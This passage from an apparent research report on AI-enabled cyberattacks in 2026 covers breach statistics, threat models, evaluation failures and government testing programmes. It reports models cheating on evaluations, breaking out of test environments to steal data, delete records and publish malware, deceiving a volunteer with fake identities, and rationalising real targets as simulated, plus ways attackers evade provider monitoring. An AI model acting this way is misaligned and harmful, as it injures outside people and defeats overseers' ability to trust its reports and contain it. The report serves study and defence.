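| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
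| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Companies filed 1,256 such reports in all of the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

A contractor and its client may both report the same leak. If that happened with every leak in October and none in September, the true October rate would be 26 a day, still 2.6 times September's. But one contractor's breach can also produce reports from dozens of clients, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such breaches have become more common. Companies also have to report possible leaks, so alarming news could lead more of them to file. However, the table leaves out most banks and telecom companies because they report elsewhere.

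The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said only that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in (ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026)), and the public evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### What the threat models and tests predicted

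Google DeepMind's cost study found that preparing tools and gathering information were the most common bottlenecks. Claude did both at Monterrey and in the espionage campaign. It also used stolen passwords to move between machines, the stage where AI helped most in the invented water-utility example. The stages singled out in the threat models seem to be the right ones. Humans still largely choose the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

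Forecasts of scale were less accurate. The simulated experts in the SaferAI study expected a ransomware group to make only 25% more attempts, even with AI much stronger than that of late 2025. Reports of unauthorised access in Japan rose fivefold between September and October. They cover every type of incident and many attackers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 25% looks far too low if AI caused even a modest part of the rise. The simulated experts also thought unreliable AI would hinder skilled spies. Claude's fabrications made some extra work for the Chinese group, but the group kept using the model.

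Both skilled groups and beginners seem to have benefited. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, while Amazon found that ARTEX let small groups run several campaigns at once. The FBI says that people with "minimal technical expertise" can now carry out complex attacks. The NCSC says the tools give a typical attacker nothing that was not already available. Both can be true, because a beginner can download the same tools as an expert without knowing how to use them. But neither agency has published data on how skilled the attackers were, so AISI and RAND's retest still documents the benefit to novices better than reports of real attacks do.

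In 2025, the NCSC forecast that only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. The prediction about other groups describes ARTEX well, but the one about states is hard to check because the most capable states are also the best at hiding their activity.

So far the attacks are faster and cheaper, but not new in kind. The NCSC found that attackers had exploited no novel weaknesses, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Most developers' thresholds focus on zero-days, which these attacks did not need. A week later the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). The models in that test found an attack route that nobody had planted, which is more than attackers have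 visibly done.

The difference is partly due to the models attackers use. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models, so tests of open models are a better guide to current attacks than tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Many real targets also appear to be less well protected than AISI's Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to solve the range, while some ARTEX users gained privileged access to real networks in under three hours, though gaining that access is only part of an attack.

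One of Amazon's findings looks new, at least economically. Attackers stole access keys for AI services and used them to run models that searched for more keys. If each stolen key leads to more than one other before its owner blocks it, the operation can grow without the attackers paying for any AI.

### Does the absence of a catastrophe mean anything?

None of these accounts describes deaths or losses on the scale of NotPetya, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. If they happened at random at an average rate of 12 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three months (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At one a year, the chance would be 78%.

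Motive could explain the lack of destructive attacks as well as inability could. The Chinese group wanted information, and Anthropic found evidence that it handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Someone with the same access could delete files instead of copying them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. States are behind about three quarters of attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A government that avoids destructive attacks now might launch them in a war.

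Defences may also explain why these attacks did not cause severe damage. At Monterrey, the defence was a password that Claude could not guess. These cases do not show that current AI is too weak to cause such damage, because none involves a group that had access, tried to cause it and failed.

### Does the rise mean anything?

A rise in reported AI attacks can come from better detection. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks a year and investigators recognise it in 10% of them, so they report 100 cases. If an official list of warning signs then raises the share to 50%, they report 500 cases the next year, even though attackers have done nothing differently. Programs like ARTEX also make a lot of noise on a network, so victims may notice a larger share of attacks than before.

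It is also uncertain when AI-assisted attacks began to rise. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Reports may have taken two months to reach the agency, or its staff may have re-examined older incidents once they knew what to look for.

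In Britain, too, attack counts have followed progress in AI only loosely. Nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, before ARTEX existed (Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*). They then held steady at about four a week into spring 2026, while models improved enormously on hacking tests (The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026)). The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, but it gave no figure, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

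People can also blame AI for incidents it did not cause. Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks had outages within days of the FBI's November alert, but no evidence has linked the outages to ARTEX (Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*).

Even so, the autumn rise is probably real. Agencies in several countries reported it, and Japan's figures do not depend on anyone recognising that AI was used. The size of the rise, and how much of it AI caused, are much less certain.

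### Why the view may get worse

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers used Anthropic's servers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions, any of which could lead attackers to run models on their own machines instead: open models become about as cost-effective as closed ones, safeguards on closed models become too strict, or most attacks don't need the best model. The popularity of DeepSeek among ARTEX users suggests that at least one of these conditions already holds for many attackers. The FBI attributes that popularity to DeepSeek's ability, low cost and lack of noticeable safeguards.

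Some of these attackers use a model that someone else runs. If they use DeepSeek's own service, a Chinese company holds the logs and may not share them. Attackers who buy access from an illegal reseller appear in the logs under the reseller's account, and those who use stolen keys appear under the victim's. Only attackers who run the model on their own machines leave no log with any provider.

This could make the published record misleading. Suppose attackers carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks in one year, 80 of them through services whose providers monitor for misuse. The next year they carry out 300, but only 60 through such services. Those providers would see attacks fall by a quarter, even though the total had tripled.

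Strict safeguards may therefore drive attackers to places where nobody can watch them. This makes evidence from victims' networks more important, though it is a poor reason to let the attackers continue. The FBI lists signs of an AI agent such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some traffic also has "artex" in its name. Names are easy to change, and the FBI warns that attackers may label their traffic "authorized" or "security-scan". Speed is harder to disguise, because an attacker who slows down to look human loses some of the advantage of using AI.

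### What to share

The same essay proposes research into recognising AI from the traces it leaves, along with *honeypots*, decoy systems that exist only to attract attackers. A honeypot for AI agents could contain a file with a written instruction, such as a request to visit a certain address. An ordinary program would not act on the instruction, but an AI agent might, revealing that it is an AI. Honeypots also record failed attacks and do not depend on victims coming forward, but they would miss an attacker who has already chosen a particular company.

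The essay also calls for a public exchange that would combine evidence from AI companies, cloud providers and others. To be useful for threat models, each shared record would need to include:

- the steps at which the attacker used AI, and how investigators know
- the model, and how the attacker got access to it
- the time of each main step
- the security measure that stopped the attack, or the weakness that let it through
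- a reference number for the event, so that a contractor and its clients do not count it several times

Records should also mark cases where models attacked real systems during tests, since no criminal was involved. With enough records of where attacks stop, risk modellers could replace some expert guesses about each step with observed rates.

Dragos's account of Monterrey has most of these details, including the failed password attempts. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, published *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) the day after Dragos's account appeared. But the break-in happened in January and the warning came in May, so another utility with a default password on the same software could have been exposed for four months without knowing it.

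## Cheating, escapes and other failures of the test environment

Some of the AI intrusions into real systems in 2026 were accidents caused by models undergoing evaluation, not attacks by criminals. These accidents happened partly because evaluators want tests to be both realistic and safe, and the two goals conflict. A realistic test matches an attacker's conditions by giving the model hacking tools and an internet connection and removing its safeguards, whereas a safe test does none of this, so that a model that misbehaves cannot hurt anyone.

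Sealing the test network or connecting it to the internet can also distort the score. An agent in a sealed network may fail only because it can't download a tool that any criminal could get, and an agent with an open connection can look up the answer.

### Forbidden shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer.

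The Decoder reports the rates for the five models, with 475 runs per model. This matches five attempts at each of AISI's 95 narrow tasks.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large to be chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suggests that training methods matter more. Five models from two companies are too few to settle the question.

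The true rates may be higher, because AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag cheating, and it probably missed some cases. Asking the models themselves could not replace this check, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since they often cheated without mentioning it. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

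### How shortcuts bias a score

Suppose that a model solves a share *p* of its runs honestly. In the runs that it would otherwise fail, it has a chance *q* of succeeding by a shortcut that nobody notices. The measured score is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

If *q* is 5%, a true score of 90% rises only to 90.5%, but a true score of 5% almost doubles, to 9.75%. The bias is worst on the hardest tasks, which show whether a model has reached a new level of ability. It would also lengthen a model's estimated time horizon, because models fail long tasks most often.

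When evaluators do notice a shortcut, they have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, the monitor flags 14 of them, and 50 of the other 86 succeed. Counting the flagged runs as failures gives a score of 50%. If the model could have solved all 14 honestly, the right score would be 64%. Leaving out the flagged runs gives 58%, which is likely to be too high, since a model has more reason to cheat on a task it can't solve. Evaluators could publish the whole range, from 50% to 64%.

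AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of them. This checking takes time and can't always make a result reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some forbidden shortcuts are evidence that a model is dangerous, because criminals don't follow the rules of a test. A model that breaks into the computer running the test has carried out a real attack, arguably a harder one than the task, whereas looking up the published answer to a puzzle shows nothing about its hacking ability. Evaluators should report the two separately, because a score that counts both as failures leaves out the evidence that the model can hack.

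AISI's starkest example was of the second kind. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI discovered an incident of its own the same week. The table includes a fourth Anthropic case, which the company disclosed in September.

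| Models | What the evaluators permitted or misconfigured | Harm | Evaluators' diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Isolated environment, which the models left through a zero-day | Entry to Hugging Face's live systems | Weak infrastructure, to judge by OpenAI's remedies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (4 runs) | Internet open by mistake; prompt said there was none | Stole credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Recklessness: the model knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
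| Claude Mythos 5 (1 run) | Same mistake | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran; entered a security firm's database | Recklessness and biased reasoning |
| Anthropic research model (1 run) | Same mistake | Broke into one company's application | Misread the evidence that the target was real, then stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (1 run) | Same mistake | Broke into outside systems | No full analysis yet; apparently no worse than the others |
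| Mythos 5 (9 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1 run), tested by AISI | Internet open on purpose; developers' cyber safeguards off | Tried to slip malicious code into public software and to deceive real people; no known damage | Persistent models, a very hard task, open internet and no live monitoring |

In Anthropic's cases, the models used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. Irregular, the testing company, built the environments where all four happened. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular has also tested OpenAI's models, so competing developers can depend on the same firm's precautions.

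Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, although the earliest case dated from January. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that he was concerned by the apparent lack of real-time monitoring.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, found in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring about incidents similar to the known ones, but less reassuring about cases in which a model gives a plausible excuse, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have fooled one type of monitor.

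### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber range. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

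The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI stresses that the agents did not escape, since it had given them internet access to download tools. It had judged the risk of that access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.

One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left online. This is a safety problem, and it also means the runs are no longer statistically independent. Resetting the test network between runs does not remove what an agent has left on the open internet.

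Much of this behaviour came after the agent could not reach its goal by the intended route. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Two of the Claude models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their simulated targets. A broken task is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because it can lead a capable model to go out of bounds. But broken tasks do not explain all of this behaviour, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

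### Whose failure was it?

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat what it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real.

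By September, Anthropic had tested these explanations by restarting the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. The research model continued the attack in most restarts, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

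Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. But it found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything.

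The revised diagnosis matters for threat models because they normally start with a human attacker, and in these incidents nobody intended to attack the victims. A company that lets an agent test its own defences could cause the same kind of accident, and a test of how much AI helps criminals would not detect that risk.

### Containment and its costs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it resumed them:

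- **Internet access.** Evaluators now have to justify any connection, where they used to grant one by default. New network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of bounds.
- **Task design.** Evaluators limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could do, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

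The NCSC helped with the work, which also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk during a test. On 1 October AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

One of the most useful developments in cyber ranges is building them without a planned attack route, as AISI did with Zero Energy. The check on task design conflicts with this approach because there is no intended solution to check. A model that believes such a range is impossible to solve may look for a way out of it, so the network controls matter more. Configuration errors also still occur. One led to an unintended head start on Zero Energy, although it exposed only simulated systems.

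Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using access credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Anthropic had suggested in July that a prompt listing the permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt might have worked for Opus 4.7, given its response to clues about authorisation, but the experiments with Mythos 5 support the Australian advice.

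Pausing tests was reasonable, since a test that harms outsiders is hard to defend, but it also reduces information about new models just when their abilities are least certain. AISI's pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI rated Astra as "critical". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff reviewed research jobs one by one before restarting them, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the strictest controls applied to Astra.

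Evaluators could recover some realism by copying common tools and manuals into the sealed network. But the more often they build convincing replicas of the internet, the more plausible it becomes that a model will mistake the real internet for one. Anthropic's research model attacked a real company after concluding that it was on a complete replica.

### Models that say they are being tested

AISI's researchers later reran their incident in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour.

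Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour when the model has said that nothing around it is real, and their results support this advice. If evaluators use the remark to excuse every attack but count every restrained run in the model's favour, the test can only give reassuring results.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested (AISI (2026)). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both could contribute. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer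 models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so those runs don't show what they would have done to a real company.

The difficulty grows as models suspect more often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model with this rate suspects a test in 192 of 200 runs and attacks outsiders in 8 of the 200. Its overall attack rate of 4% doesn't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If all 8 attacks came in the 8 runs without suspicion, the model attacks every time it believes the situation is real, but if none did, it may never attack in that situation.

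Sorting the runs by what the model wrote helps only a little. Even if none of the 8 runs in which the model expressed no suspicion contained an attack, the true attack rate in such runs could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Sorting also assumes that models write down what they suspect, which may not always be true. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

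These doubts are much more about what a model will choose to do than what it can do. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whatever it believes about the network. But willingness matters to cyber risk too, because developers rely on models to refuse criminals. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 told the model it was testing clients' defences. If models behave less carefully when they believe an attack is an exercise, criminals can easily get their help by calling it one.

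Tests on real networks would avoid part of the problem, because a model that treated its surroundings as real would be correct. But such tests would bring back the risk that containment is meant to remove.

### Protecting the evaluators

Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves because they may hold unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and private tasks with their solutions. According to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release in April 2026, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

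Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map such risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including AI company staff and outside evaluators. They describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information to test properly.

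Their main tool is the Access–Risk Matrix. It lists six types of access, which range from sending a model questions to seeing its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. It rates how serious each of seven risks would be for each type:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
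- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

The report then matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator who only needs to run a model on a cyber range doesn't need a copy of it, so the developer could keep the model on its own servers and issue a login that expires when the test ends. This would prevent the theft of a copy from the evaluator and limit the damage from a stolen password, without making the test less realistic.

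The severity ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise the matrix. Google supported the project and has an interest in the result because it is a developer that decides how much access to give, although evaluators also took part. The study does not cover open models, which anyone can download, or access by government regulators, some of whom have since taken an interest in the 2026 incidents.

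The report appeared in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. Most of its seven risks concern people who steal, alter or misuse a model, and no heading is devoted to a model that attacks outsiders during a test. Adding one would widen the group that needs protection to include those outsiders. A developer and an evaluator can divide their own risks by contract, but the volunteer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not party to any agreement and did not know a test was under way.

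## How governments bring the experts together

A contract between a developer and an evaluator also leaves out many of the people whose knowledge a threat model needs. Intelligence agencies and plant operators, for example, normally take no part in a company's tests. Governments are well placed to bring them in because they hold secret intelligence and can invite competing companies to the same meeting. Government programmes differ most in who takes part, who sees the results and what happens afterwards.

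### Britain: an institute and its contractors

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff know how to test AI models, and the NCSC's staff know how real attackers work. Both are part of the government, which should make it easier for them to share secret material. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy and helped AISI make its tests safer after the July 2026 incident.

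AISI buys other skills from outside organisations. SpecterOps helped build its ranges, and RAND ran the trial with human attackers. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation rather than an offensive-security firm, won a £5 million contract for research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The award notice, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and a final value twice the initial estimate. Many organisations evidently want this work, but the number of bids doesn't show how many bidders employ experts in both AI and security.

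AISI keeps its own tasks private but publishes many of the results. It had tested models for about two years before it released its first overview of the trends for governments, industry and the public. It advises decision-makers but does not license models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI decided the restrictions, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

### The EU: workshops first, then tests

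The EU's programme comes closest to the sequence the Frontier Model Forum recommends, in which experts agree on a threat model before anyone chooses a test. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help. The tender notice, the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, such as cyber offence, and the sixth pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents.

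The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks, though the details vary:

1. Hold workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds.
2. Fit existing public tests into this framework.
3. Build new tests that are private to the Commission.
4. Write a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk.
5. Run complex evaluations on request, such as uplift studies.
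6. Brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

If the workshops set clear thresholds, the Commission could hold every developer to the same standard. It cannot do so using the companies' own definitions of "material" or "meaningful" help. However, the notice does not require numerical thresholds, so the workshops could also produce similarly vague terms.

For the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists a team of AI testers, specialists in biological threats, and SaferAI, which led the quantitative study of cyber risk. Subcontractors supply threat modelling and build the tests. A cyber team with the same balance would combine offensive-security experts, risk modellers and test engineers. It would still need to invite people who run power stations or hospitals.

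FAR.AI expects its work to take three years. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 200-fold during a three-year contract. A threshold defined as a score on a particular test would be out of date long before the contract ended, while one defined by the size or probability of harm could remain in use with new tests.

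Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand information about a model, test it, require safeguards, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have the model withdrawn. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these powers and concedes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a European testing organisation in 2027, and the organisation must cover cybersecurity.

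A second plan, from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Commission's research centre, is to set up a platform by the end of 2026 where infrastructure operators and public authorities can try out AI on cyber ranges. Participants bring their own tools and pay their own costs. The organisers want to reuse existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies that contribute a range may receive aggregated results in return.

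The platform is for testing AI as a defensive tool, and the European Commission keeps it separate from the assessment of dangerous models. This separation may waste some of the operators' knowledge. A faithful simulation of a hospital network is equally useful for testing AI attackers and AI defenders, and hospital staff would need to check its realism only once.

### The United States: from a standards body to the NSA

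The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, set up in November 2024, linked the institute with defence, energy and homeland-security officials. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

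CAISI also builds tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how CAISI and the testing company Scale AI made DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 models. The government still makes the policy decisions.

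Scale calls this arrangement a possible "blueprint" for other fields, though it has a commercial interest in repeating it. The division of labour would suit cyber tests, but the process might be too slow. The partners published their first benchmark 20 months after announcing their agreement in February 2025, whereas scores on the CyberGym benchmark quadrupled in less than a year.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the leading role in cyber testing to the security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to produce two things within 60 days. One was a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can

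- ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it
- help the government choose those partners.

NIST has only a consulting role. Infrastructure operators help run a separate clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and some may get early access to models as trusted partners, but the order gives them no part in designing the benchmark. The agencies may consult them anyway. If they don't, the benchmark could contain errors that only an operator would catch, such as a wrong assumption about whether staff can run a water plant by hand.

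The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It would not publish the framework, give the testing metrics or name a starting date, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the document, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

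The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government released 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out, and Marcus (2026) published part of the release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

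In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it bans companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Such a ban would have ended AISI's pre-release tests of American models. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, so either there is no ban or it allows exceptions.

### Testing across borders

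Institutes in different countries can use each other's results only if they test in similar ways. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises to work on this, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third tested AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests. The exercise was as much about methods as about scores, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that small changes in test design can alter the results significantly.

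Different scoring rules alone can make institutes appear to disagree. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and three institutes each allow five attempts. The first reports the average success rate, which is 30%. The second counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The third requires a majority of attempts to succeed and gets 16%. All three have measured the same ability correctly, but a minister who saw the three figures would probably conclude that the institutes disagreed. Differences in token budgets, tools and prompts widen the gap and are harder to correct afterwards than differences in scoring.

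A year later AISI and CAISI assessed a single model together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested it on ExploitBench, using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step office range. The table also includes the top US models' average ExploitBench score, from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

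| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker wants (of 41) | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full solutions of The Last Ones in 10 runs | 1 | – | Up to 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models. The zero in the second row does not rule out some ability, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would still have a 5% chance of failing on all 41. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Their estimates for other models draw on many more tasks.

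For defenders, the change over time matters more than the gap with the best US models. No model had solved The Last Ones before April 2026, but by July Kimi K3, which criminals would soon be able to download, had solved it in one of ten runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged with the same token budget. That fits AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025, was less concerning because CAISI found it only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model.

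The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what a criminal can get from the models may therefore be much smaller than the gap in the table.

The two governments could use the assessment only to warn defenders, because neither could decide whether a Chinese company released its model. For that purpose, a preliminary result four days before the planned download date was more useful than a complete one in the autumn. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the model was available to download.

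### What fifty experts thought in July 2025
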